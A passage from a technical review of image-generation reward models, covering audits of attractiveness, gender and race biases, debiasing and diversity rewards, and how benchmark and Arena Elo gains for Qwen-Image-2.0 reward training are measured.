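The researchers then reversed the selection, so that the real photographs were more attractive than the AI-generated faces. The photographs now led, but by only about 12 points. One reason is that the two groups now differed by 10 points in average attractiveness, compared with 34 before. The participants may also have seen little difference in quality between the two groups, so the first result doesn't necessarily mean that visibly worse images beat better ones.

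Mannering and colleagues present the simulation as evidence of a possible weakness, not as a measurement of any real leaderboard. Real leaderboards include many prompts without faces, and two competing generators are unlikely to produce faces that differ so much in attractiveness.

### The same preference in reward models

To test reward models, the researchers took 100 CelebA-HQ portraits and used an editing network to strengthen or weaken one of 40 attributes at a time, such as "young", "pale skin" or "attractive". Five preference models scored each of the resulting 16,000 images with the caption "a photo of a face". The table shows how closely each model's score followed the strength of the "attractive" edit.

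| Reward model | Correlation with attractiveness | Rank among the 40 attributes |
|---|---|---|
| HPSv2.1 | 0.68 | 1 |
| PickScore | 0.64 | 1 |
| HPSv3 | 0.52 | 1 |
| MPS | 0.49 | 1 (level with "pointy nose") |
| ImageReward | 0.30 | 4 |

Mannering and colleagues used plain CLIP and an aesthetic predictor as controls, and attractiveness wasn't among the top five attributes for either. PickScore and HPSv2.1 both started from CLIP, so they probably acquired the bias from the human preferences they were trained on.

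ImageReward may be less biased because of the instructions its raters received. They judged images on prompt match, fidelity and harmlessness, whereas PickScore's raters chose the image they personally preferred. This explanation fits the user study, but the two reward models also differ in other ways. More detailed captions reduced the correlation for most models and eliminated it for ImageReward.

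Making a face more attractive may also change other things about the image, so the researchers repeated the test on unedited photographs. They used HPSv3, the only one of the five models with real photographs in its training data. Its scores had a correlation of 0.35 with attractiveness labels in each of two collections, which accounts for about 12% of the variation in scores.

### Optimising the noise instead of the generator

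Both audits also tested what happens when a reward model guides changes to a picture. For this they mainly used ReNO (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024), which adjusts the starting noise for one picture at a time and leaves the generator's weights unchanged.

It uses generators that turn noise ε into a finished picture G(ε, c) in a single step, where c is the prompt. The program can therefore trace the reward's gradient back to the noise without going through dozens of steps. It repeats the update

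ε ← ε + η·∇[K(ε) + λ·R(G(ε, c), c)]

Here R is the reward, λ is its weight and η sets the size of each change. The term K(ε) keeps the overall size of the noise close to that of ordinary random noise, because unusual noise can produce bad pictures.

Eyring and colleagues recommend combining several reward models and stopping after about 50 updates to limit reward hacking. The audits used one reward model at a time, which makes it easier to see which model caused a change but may exaggerate the change.

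### When the prompt asks for an unattractive face

Mannering and colleagues used the prompt "a photo of an unattractive face" and made 20 updates towards a higher HPSv2.1 score. They used a separate network to rate attractiveness from 0 to 1. Average predicted attractiveness rose from 0.15 to 0.87 with the generator PixArt-α and from 0.49 to 0.69 with SDXL-Turbo.

The average HPSv2.1 score for PixArt-α rose from 0.284 to 0.348, even though HPSv2.1 receives the prompt as input and should have given lower scores to more attractive faces that didn't match it. The reward model's bias toward attractive faces outweighed the prompt, as it did with the unconventional pictures that Guo and colleagues tested.

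The attractiveness predictor agreed with the CelebA labels on 81% of test photographs, and it learned the taste of one group of raters. These limitations could affect the exact figures, but they are unlikely to explain a rise from 0.15 to 0.87.

Apparent age and gender changed too. In a smaller test with 300 pictures from three prompts, a classifier labelled 61 faces as male before optimisation and female afterwards, and only 3 the other way round. Nearly all the faces that changed age group became younger. The classifier labelled every face as White before and after, so this test can't show whether HPSv2.1 would change a person's apparent race.

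The researchers also used gradients from reward models to update the weights of two generators, training Stable Diffusion 1.5 with HPSv2.1 and a small face generator with PickScore. Predicted attractiveness rose in both cases. The small generator's faces also became younger and more often female, and some changed from looking non-White to looking White.

### Sexualised pictures of women

The second audit, *Bias at the End of the Score* (Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues, 2026), used ReNO with three one-step generators and made 100 updates per picture. The first set of prompts described full-body photographs of people in everyday situations, such as eating pizza or holding a book. Each prompt specified male or female, and many also specified a race.

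A classifier then labelled each picture as neutral or as having a low, medium or high level of sexual or otherwise unsuitable content. Abdel Magid and colleagues counted every picture rated above neutral. Optimising for PickScore raised the share of these pictures by 19 percentage points for women and 7 for men. The largest increase for any pairing of reward model and generator was 25 points, for PickScore with PixArt-α.

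A second measure, the share of the visible person that is bare body skin, also increased 2.3 times as much for women as for men under PickScore. This supports the main result without relying on the same classifier. The training data may be one source of the problem. PickScore was trained on choices made by anonymous users of a website, and earlier research found child sexual abuse material in that dataset.

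### Changes in apparent race

The next experiment used prompts that named an occupation but no race or gender, such as "photo of a doctor". The generators rarely produced varied people from these prompts, so the researchers searched for starting noise that would. For each combination of race, gender and occupation, they made reference pictures with another generator. They then adjusted the noise until the neutral prompt gave a similar picture, and started ReNO from that noise.

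They classified the people by comparing CLIP embeddings of the pictures with those of portraits from the Chicago Face Database, whose subjects had reported their own race and gender. The table shows how many of the people who looked non-White before optimisation looked White after it.

| Reward model | Changed from non-White to White |
|---|---|
| HPS | 89.2% |
| ImageReward | 76.1% |
| CLIP | 36.2% |

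For Black people alone, the figure was above 80% with both HPS and ImageReward. People who looked White at the start almost always stayed White. ImageReward also changed more than 39% of women into men.

The method may overstate the effect. The search had pushed the noise towards pictures that the generators seldom make from these prompts, so almost any further change might return them to their usual output. But when the researchers ran ReNO in reverse to lower the reward, the people in the pictures mostly kept their apparent race, which shows that the direction of the reward matters. The size of the effect in ordinary use is less certain, because the experiment made twice as many updates as Eyring and colleagues recommend and relied on CLIP to judge race.

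### Scores for nearly matching pictures

Abdel Magid and colleagues also scored existing sets of pictures that differ mainly in the race and gender of the person shown. They fitted the equation

score = β_0 + β_1·race + β_2·gender + β_3·(race × gender) + error

The coefficients measure how much the score depends on each trait, and the last one measures effects specific to a combination of traits, such as being a Black woman. The pictures aren't perfectly matched, because they may also differ in earrings, facial hair or background.

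HPS and ImageReward generally ranked images of White people highest and images of Asian people lowest, even for unflattering prompts such as "a photo of a dishonest person". VQAScore instead ranked images of White people highest for positive descriptions and much lower for negative ones. Replacing a preference model with VQAScore, which scores images using a question about the prompt, therefore doesn't necessarily remove bias.

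Occupations produced the largest gender differences. Reward models tended to give pictures of men higher scores for jobs that mostly men do in the United States, and pictures of women higher scores for jobs that mostly women do. Men also scored higher for many jobs held mainly by women, but the reverse didn't happen. The gender differences were smaller in pictures with uniforms and realistic backgrounds.

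### From rater to score to picture

The audits begin at different points, and neither traces a bias from ratings to a trained generator. Cai, Qiu and colleagues (2025) do this for video in *From Preferences to Prejudice*. They took pairs from two public collections in which one picture showed a man and the other a woman, and checked which one raters preferred for each activity. They then tested the reward models on controlled pictures and used each model to tune a video generator with reward gradients.

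The table gives score gaps in standard deviations, and a positive gap means that men scored higher on average. The last column, converted from the paper's gender index, shows the percentage of videos that show a man when the prompt specifies ethnicity but not gender.

| Reward model | Raters' preference | Score gap | Men in videos |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 90% |
| HPSv2.0 | Men, for 18 of 26 activities | +0.60 | 96% |
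| HPSv2.1 | Data not public | −0.10 | 61% |
| PickScore | Women, for 11 of 18 activities | −0.12 | 69% |

Where the rating data are public, the reward model's scores match the raters' preference, and the videos change in the same direction. But reward training doesn't always make a generator's bias worse. Before reward training, the generator mostly showed men, so a reward model that slightly favours women made its videos more balanced. Two versions of HPS moved the generator in opposite directions, so a result for one version may not hold for the next.

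The results for ethnicity were also mixed. Given only the prompt "a person", the original generator showed people from four of the seven ethnic groups that Cai and colleagues tracked. Tuning with either version of HPS reduced this to two groups. Tuning with PickScore raised it to five, although most of the people still looked White.

### What could differ under GRPO

None of these experiments used GRPO. ReNO never changes the generator's weights, and the others used the reward model's gradient directly. GRPO learns from pictures the generator already makes, so the same bias might take longer to appear or have a smaller effect. Most of the reward models in these experiments were older public ones built on CLIP or BLIP, whereas the Qwen system combines several fine-tuned VLMs.

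GRPO can remove a bias or enlarge it. As with the face scorer, an error that is the same for every picture in a group cancels out. One sample prompt in the Qwen report describes an East Asian female doctor in her mid-thirties. If a reward model scored all such women 0.1 too low, the error would not affect training on that prompt.

Suppose the group for the prompt "a doctor" contains two pictures of men and two of women, all equally good, but the men score 3.6 for aesthetics and the women 3.5. After normalisation, the men get +1 and the women −1. Real scores also vary for other reasons, which would weaken the effect in any one group. But over thousands of prompts, random differences tend to cancel out, while a consistent bias accumulates.

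### Changing the ratings or correcting the score

The simplest remedy is to ask raters about fidelity instead of personal preference, which reduced the bias but didn't remove it in Mannering and colleagues' study. Participants who took longer also tended to show less bias, but this could have been chance. Asking separate questions about each aspect of an image or setting a minimum viewing time might also help, though the researchers haven't tested either.

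Another option is to correct the score afterwards. If S is the original score and A is predicted attractiveness, the corrected score is

S′ = S + b_0·A + b_1

The researchers choose b_0 and b_1 to minimise

‖S − S′‖² + λ·I(A; S′)

The first term keeps the new scores close to the old ones. The second is the mutual information between attractiveness and the new score, which is zero when the two are statistically independent.

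Suppose b_0 is −2 and b_1 is 1. A picture with a score of 8.0 and an attractiveness of 0.9 gets 7.2, while one with a score of 7.0 and an attractiveness of 0.2 gets 7.6, so the second picture now ranks higher.

This correction reduced the correlation between HPSv3 scores and attractiveness from 0.33 to 0.09 for pictures from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Across four reward models and five generators, the correlations ranged from 0.07 to 0.35 before correction and were at most 0.11 afterward.

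The researchers didn't train a generator on the corrected score or check whether the score agreed better with careful judgements of quality. A warped face probably gets a low attractiveness rating too, so the correction could partly cancel the deserved penalty for the distortion. A generator might also learn to produce images whose attractiveness the predictor underestimates, since a lower prediction raises the reward.

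### Rewarding a balanced group

Correcting each picture's score doesn't ensure that a group of pictures shows a range of people, so two newer methods reward variety within the group. Both work with GRPO-style training.

Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *HoloFair*, classify the people in each group by gender, age and race, then give rarer categories a higher reward. In a group of N pictures, each picture in a category with N_k members gets approximately

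log((N − N_k)/N_k)

With six men and two women, each picture of a man gets −1.10 and each picture of a woman gets +1.10. With four of each, every picture gets 0. For traits with more than two categories, the method also subtracts the average across categories, so a balanced group still gets 0.

Onoda, Parmas and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Axis Max@K Reinforcement Learning for Representative Diversity in Text-to-Image Generation*, avoid assigning each picture to a single category. A classifier scores every picture for every category, and the group's reward is the sum of the best scores:

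G = max_i r_1(x_i) + … + max_i r_D(x_i)

Each picture gets credit for how much the group's best scores would fall without it. Suppose three pictures score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 for the first category and 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for the second. Removing the first picture lowers the best score for the first category by 0.1, while removing the third lowers the best score for the second category by 0.5. The third picture therefore gets the most credit, because it is the only one that scores high for the second category.

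They trained Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way and tested it on 200 new occupation prompts. Their balance score is 1 when all five perceived-race categories are equally common. As measured by a VLM not used in training, the score rose from 0.29 to 0.64. A count-based method similar to Chen and colleagues' reached 0.39. PickScore and a measure of prompt-following didn't fall.

Equal shares of each group are a useful default when a prompt says only "doctor", but they can be wrong when the prompt implies a particular place, period or family. These methods also depend on classifiers that sort people by appearance, and Onoda and colleagues have to choose the categories in advance.

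### When attractiveness is the goal

Qwen's portrait reward is a harder case because its raters were asked to judge facial attractiveness. A high correlation between its scores and attractiveness would mean the model had learned its task. Subtracting predicted attractiveness from those scores would remove part of what the developers wanted.

Mannering and colleagues propose that attractiveness should affect the score only when the prompt explicitly asks for it. One of the Qwen report's sample prompts asks for a beautiful young woman under a flowering tree, so a more attractive face fits the request better. The prompt for the doctor mentions her glasses, hair and expression, but not beauty, so under this rule her attractiveness should not affect the score.

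Under Guo and colleagues' standard, the doctor could still be attractive by default, as long as an explicit request could change that. But with faces, the default affects who appears as well as how good the picture looks. PickScore's scores correlated at 0.56 with edits that made a face look younger, and HPSv2.1's at −0.58 with edits that made it look chubbier. A default based on these scores could therefore give users a young, slim doctor when they had asked only for a doctor. Mannering and colleagues also cite research linking idealised images of faces to dissatisfaction with one's own appearance, though they didn't study this effect themselves.

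Developers could train separate scores for attractiveness and for realistic skin, hair and anatomy, then weight attractiveness according to the prompt. *PortraitAes* (2026) similarly combines six specialist scores with weights that depend on the user's intent. Xu and colleagues set their weights by prompt category, which is less precise because it ignores whether the user asks for beauty.

Developers could test for side effects by giving the generator the same neutral prompts before and after reward training and comparing the age, gender, race and attractiveness of the people in the pictures. The Qwen report doesn't include such a test, so it's unclear whether its portrait reward has narrowed the range of faces the generator produces.

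## What reward training has gained, and how the gains are measured

Xu and colleagues tested whether their generator's pictures got better, first with a learned judge and then with public votes, but they didn't check who appears in the pictures. Both tests are more independent of the training than Flow-GRPO's GenEval result, where the measure was also the reward, though each still has something in common with the training.

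### A benchmark from the same team

The learned judge, a VLM called Q-Judger, comes from *Qwen-Image-Bench* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 1,000 prompts, half of them short and half long. It checks each picture on up to 56 specific points, such as anatomy or the accuracy of lettering. It gives each point 0 for a clear defect, 1 for no defect or 2 for exceptional work, which count as 0, 60 and 100. Averaging these values gives scores for five broad areas and an overall score.

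The table shows Qwen-Image-2.0 before and after reward training. The last column compares each gain with the gap between the best and worst of the 18 generators in the benchmark paper.

| Area | Before | After | Gain | Share of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality | 52.29 | 54.39 | 2.10 | 21% |
| Aesthetics | 57.10 | 58.67 | 1.57 | 9% |
| Alignment | 57.64 | 59.28 | 1.64 | 9% |
| Real-world fidelity | 47.54 | 51.83 | 4.29 | 30% |
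| Creative generation | 58.22 | 64.94 | 6.72 | 22% |
| Overall | 55.23 | 57.84 | 2.61 | 16% |

The overall gain is enough to move the generator from ninth place to fifth. Aesthetics and alignment gain the least, even though each has its own reward. Generators' scores differ most on creative generation, so a large gain in points is easier there, but aesthetics and alignment still gain the least after adjusting for this. Lettering may explain part of the pattern, because the benchmark counts it under creative generation and the Qwen team gave the alignment reward extra weight on typography prompts.

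The judge and the reward models come from overlapping teams and the same model family. Of the 28 people who wrote the Qwen-Image-2.0-RL report, 21 also worked on the benchmark paper. Q-Judger is a fine-tuned version of Qwen3.6-27B, and the reward models are also fine-tuned Qwen models. The generator processes its prompts with another Qwen model, Qwen3-VL (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report*).

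The judge's training labels are one of its strengths. Eighty art-school graduates scored more than 130,000 pictures without knowing which generator had made them, and each picture received scores from at least three people. Li and colleagues criticise benchmarks that get such labels from another company's VLM, because the judge then inherits that model's mistakes.

Senior experts also rated the 18 generators from 1 to 10, which allows a check on whether Q-Judger favours models from its own family. Their ranking and Q-Judger's have a correlation of 0.92. One entry, Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, has exactly the same six scores as the reward-trained model, so the two are almost certainly the same. It comes fifth in both rankings. Q-Judger ranks an older model, Qwen Image 2512, twelfth, while the experts rank it eighth. These rankings therefore give no sign of favouritism.

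The judge can get fairly large gaps wrong. It scores Seedream 4.0 above Qwen Image 2512 by 4.15 points, but the experts rate Qwen Image 2512 higher, at 5.45 to 4.80. That gap of 4.15 points is larger than the 2.61-point gain from reward training. The judge may well be more reliable when it compares two versions of one generator, because they share a style. The published expert ratings can't settle this because they don't include the original Qwen-Image-2.0.

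A benchmark also becomes less useful as a test once developers start optimising for it. Li and colleagues recommend their benchmark as a "trustworthy optimization signal", though neither they nor Xu and colleagues say that Q-Judger served as a reward. The benchmark could still have influenced training indirectly. The *Qwen-Image-2.0 Technical Report* describes an automated loop that collects failures from standard evaluations and user feedback, then adjusts the rewards to fix some of them. The report doesn't name the evaluations, but if they include Qwen-Image-Bench, the team has been tuning its rewards to its own test.

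### What the public votes add

Public votes don't depend on a learned judge. Users see two pictures made from the same prompt, without the names of the generators, and choose one. After reward training, Qwen-Image-2.0's Elo rating rose from 1115 to 1193 for new pictures and from 1256 to 1349 for edits. For a rating difference D, the expected share of wins is

1/(1 + 10^(−D/400))

A rating difference of 78 implies a 61% win rate, and a difference of 93 implies 63%, so users would still prefer the original in about four of ten direct comparisons. These win rates are estimates because each rating comes from votes against many generators, and Xu and colleagues don't report direct comparisons between the two versions.

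They don't give vote counts or margins of error either, but chance is an unlikely explanation. If each rating had a margin of error of 10 points, the gain for new pictures would still be between 64 and 92 points, which corresponds to a win rate of 59% to 63%.

A second leaderboard offers a rough check on the 78-point difference in the Qwen report. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Text to Image Leaderboard* rated Qwen Image 2.0, released in March, at 961 and Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, released in April, at 1029. The margins were 8 and 9 points. The difference of 68 points is close to the Qwen figure. But Artificial Analysis doesn't say whether the March release is the version without reward training, and the Pro version costs more than twice as much per picture, so the two may differ in more than reward training.

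Reward training and the distillation that followed it added about as many points as each of two new model versions did. *MAI-Image-2.6 launches at No. 2 on Arena* (Microsoft AI, 2026) reports a gain of 79 points over the company's previous release. Arena (2026), which almost certainly ran the votes in the Qwen report, put Qwen-Image-3.0-Pro at 1,263 in August, 72 points above Qwen-Image-2.0-Pro at 1,191.

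Such a lead doesn't last long. In text-to-image generation, Qwen-Image-2.0 ranked ninth in April with a rating of 1,168, while the Pro version ranked only 15th in August despite its higher rating. In image editing, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst led Arena's leaderboard of 16 November 2026 with a rating of 1,519, and the model in 15th place had 1,391. An editing model still rated 1,349 would be outside the top 15 and would beat the leader in about 27% of votes. The highest-ranked open model on that list is Qwen-Image-2.1, a later release.

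The votes have limits too. Each one compares single pictures, so a generator isn't penalized for drawing nearly the same face for every user. The votes also don't show whether people preferred a picture for its beauty or its accuracy, or an edit because it was well made or because it preserved the background. Xu and colleagues break the ratings down into eight categories, all of which improved, but most of these seem to be kinds of picture, such as photorealism, rather than reasons for preferring one.

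Attractive faces may account for some of the gain, since they can raise Elo ratings and Qwen's portrait reward favours them. They probably don't account for all of it, because the largest gain, 93 points, was for 3D modelling, where realistic faces should be less common.

### Does a better reward model give a better generator?

Qwen's results compare models with and without reward training. To test whether the reward model's quality matters, researchers have to train the same generator several times and change only the scorer. Zhao and colleagues did this with Qwen-Image-Edit-2509, using their own FIRM-Edit-8B and two general-purpose VLMs as scorers. The second column gives each scorer's average error on human-rated edits, and the remaining columns give a VLM's scores for the trained editors.

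| Reward model | Error | GEdit-Bench: following the instruction | GEdit-Bench: picture quality | GEdit-Bench: overall | ImgEdit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.15 | 7.86 | 7.54 | 4.35 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.87 | 8.04 | 8.22 | 7.69 | 4.36 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.90 | 7.94 | 8.16 | 7.65 | 4.28 |
| FIRM-Edit-8B | 0.62 | 8.25 | 8.20 | 7.84 | 4.42 |

Reward models with smaller errors trained better editors, as measured by both GEdit-Bench's overall score and ImgEdit. FIRM-Edit-8B raised the GEdit-Bench score by 0.30 and the ImgEdit score by 0.07, while the 32B model raised the first by 0.11 and lowered the second by 0.07. All three reward models improved picture quality by about the same amount, but only FIRM-Edit-8B made the editor better at following instructions, and the other two made it slightly worse.

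For generating new pictures, a reward model with a smaller error did not always train a better generator. FIRM-Gen-8B again had the smallest error and trained the best generator on all five scores. But Qwen3-VL-32B, with an error of 0.54, trained a worse generator than Qwen3-VL-8B, with an error of 0.63, on three of the five. On GenEval, the generator scored 0.70 with the larger model and 0.76 with the smaller one. Even without extra training as a reward model, Qwen3-VL-8B produced most of the improvement.

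The ImgEdit differences are small, and the two editing benchmarks don't always rank models in the same order. UniWorld-Qwen-Image-Edit, another editor trained with rewards, scores lower than FIRM's editor on GEdit-Bench (7.76 against 7.84) but higher on ImgEdit (4.48 against 4.42).

In the PreserveReward paper, Li and colleagues ran a similar comparison on the newer Qwen-Image-2.1. They trained small add-ons with GRPO, using 16 edits per instruction, and had GPT-6.1 Sol judge how well the results preserved everything outside the requested change. The table shows some of the reward models they tested. Accuracy is the share of consistency pairs in EditScore's test that each reward model ranked correctly. GEdit-Bench scores are out of 10 and KRIS-Bench scores are out of 5.

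| Reward model | Accuracy | GEdit-Bench v1 | GEdit-Bench v2 | KRIS-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 8.86 | 8.83 | 3.67 |
| FIRM-8B | 53.7% | 8.75 | 8.61 | 3.41 |
| EditScore-72B | 58.6% | 8.73 | 8.70 | 3.28 |
| EditScore-7B | 59.1% | 8.93 | 8.92 | 3.62 |
| RationalRewards-8B-Edit | 65.4% | 8.47 | 8.29 | 3.33 |
| PreserveReward-27B | 84.7% | 8.99 | 9.02 | 4.07 |

PreserveReward is the most accurate reward model and produced the best editor on all three benchmarks. Among the other reward models, accuracy is a poor predictor of editing performance. RationalRewards ranks more pairs correctly than FIRM or either EditScore model, yet training with it led to the lowest GEdit-Bench scores in the table. Bai and colleagues similarly found that a more accurate reward model had no clear advantage over EditScore-72B.

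This comparison has a serious gap because all three benchmark scores measure only preservation. An editor that returned its input unchanged would get full marks. Li and colleagues show sample pictures in which their editor carries out the instructions, but they give no scores for this. Some of the rise from 3.67 to 4.07 could therefore come from making smaller changes, and the lower scores for other reward models may partly reflect bolder edits.

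FIRM's reward model improved results in its developers' experiment but worsened them in this one. The two experiments used different generators, algorithms and measures, so their results don't strictly contradict each other. But each team's reward model did better on the measures that team chose. A stronger test would use measures chosen by outsiders and cover both execution and preservation.

### When the judge shares the reward model's errors

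If a VLM supplies the reward and another VLM measures the result, the two may make the same mistakes. Suppose a picture has true quality q and vividness v, and both models overrate vivid colours:

reward = q + 0.5·v

judge's score = q + 0.4·v

If training raises v by 1 and leaves q unchanged, the reward rises by 0.5 and the judge's score by 0.4. The pictures are only more colourful, but the judge's higher score makes them seem better. The score from a judge without this bias towards colour would not rise.

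The reward model and the model used for evaluation can also miss the same errors. If neither detects that an edit has changed the lettering on a shop sign, training doesn't discourage the change and the evaluation doesn't record it.

How much this affects a result depends on how similar the two models' errors are. Using a judge from another family, as with GPT-6.1 Sol and the Qwen-based PreserveReward, helps but doesn't guarantee that the errors differ. GPT-6.1 Sol ranked 82.7% of the consistency pairs in EditScore's test correctly, so it misses some changes too. Models from different companies can also learn the same preferences from similar data.

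Q-Judger and Qwen's reward models have other similarities, but fine-tuning on expert labels can remove errors the underlying VLM would otherwise make. Q-Judger is clearly not lenient on anatomy, since none of the 18 generators scores above 20.9 out of 100. Li and colleagues list anatomy among the remaining weaknesses of Qwen Image 2.0 Pro, even though the portrait reward checks for wrong finger counts and unnatural proportions. They don't report an anatomy score for the original model, so it isn't clear whether the reward helped.

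Human votes can have the same problem. If voters share the raters' preference for attractive faces, they will tend to choose pictures from a generator that has learned it. In the formulas above, v could stand for attractiveness, with a positive weight for the voters too. A higher Elo rating is good evidence that people like the pictures more, but it can't rule out that the training exaggerated a bias the voters share, and it wouldn't reveal a flaw that people overlook when they choose quickly.

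### What a better test would include

The most useful addition would be blind human ratings of separate properties. For new pictures, raters could separately judge the match with the prompt, anatomy, texture and beauty. For edits, they could separately judge whether the requested change was made and whether anything else changed. The Qwen team already has a suitable procedure and trained annotators. Rating the two teacher models as well as the original and final models would separate the effect of reward training from that of distillation.

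Such a test needn't be very large. If the new version truly wins 61% of comparisons, about 160 comparisons on different prompts give an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a smaller effect on one property, such as a 55% win rate, would take about 780 comparisons.

Measuring likeness requires a face-recognition network that was not used in training, as in IPRO's evaluation. The target is the similarity between two real photographs of the same person. Raters would also have to check whether the face has the requested expression and angle.

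Developers could measure variety by comparing sets of correct pictures from before and after training, as *What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* did. They could also use these sets to check whether training had changed who appears in them.

Some test prompts should ask for things that the rewards don't cover or may even punish, such as a named painting style, a well-known person, deliberate blur or an unattractive face. With such prompts, evaluators could measure the loss of styles and celebrities that Xu and colleagues saw only in sample pictures. Part of the prompt set should also stay private, because developers can train on published prompts, as they now can with all 1,000 from Qwen-Image-Bench.
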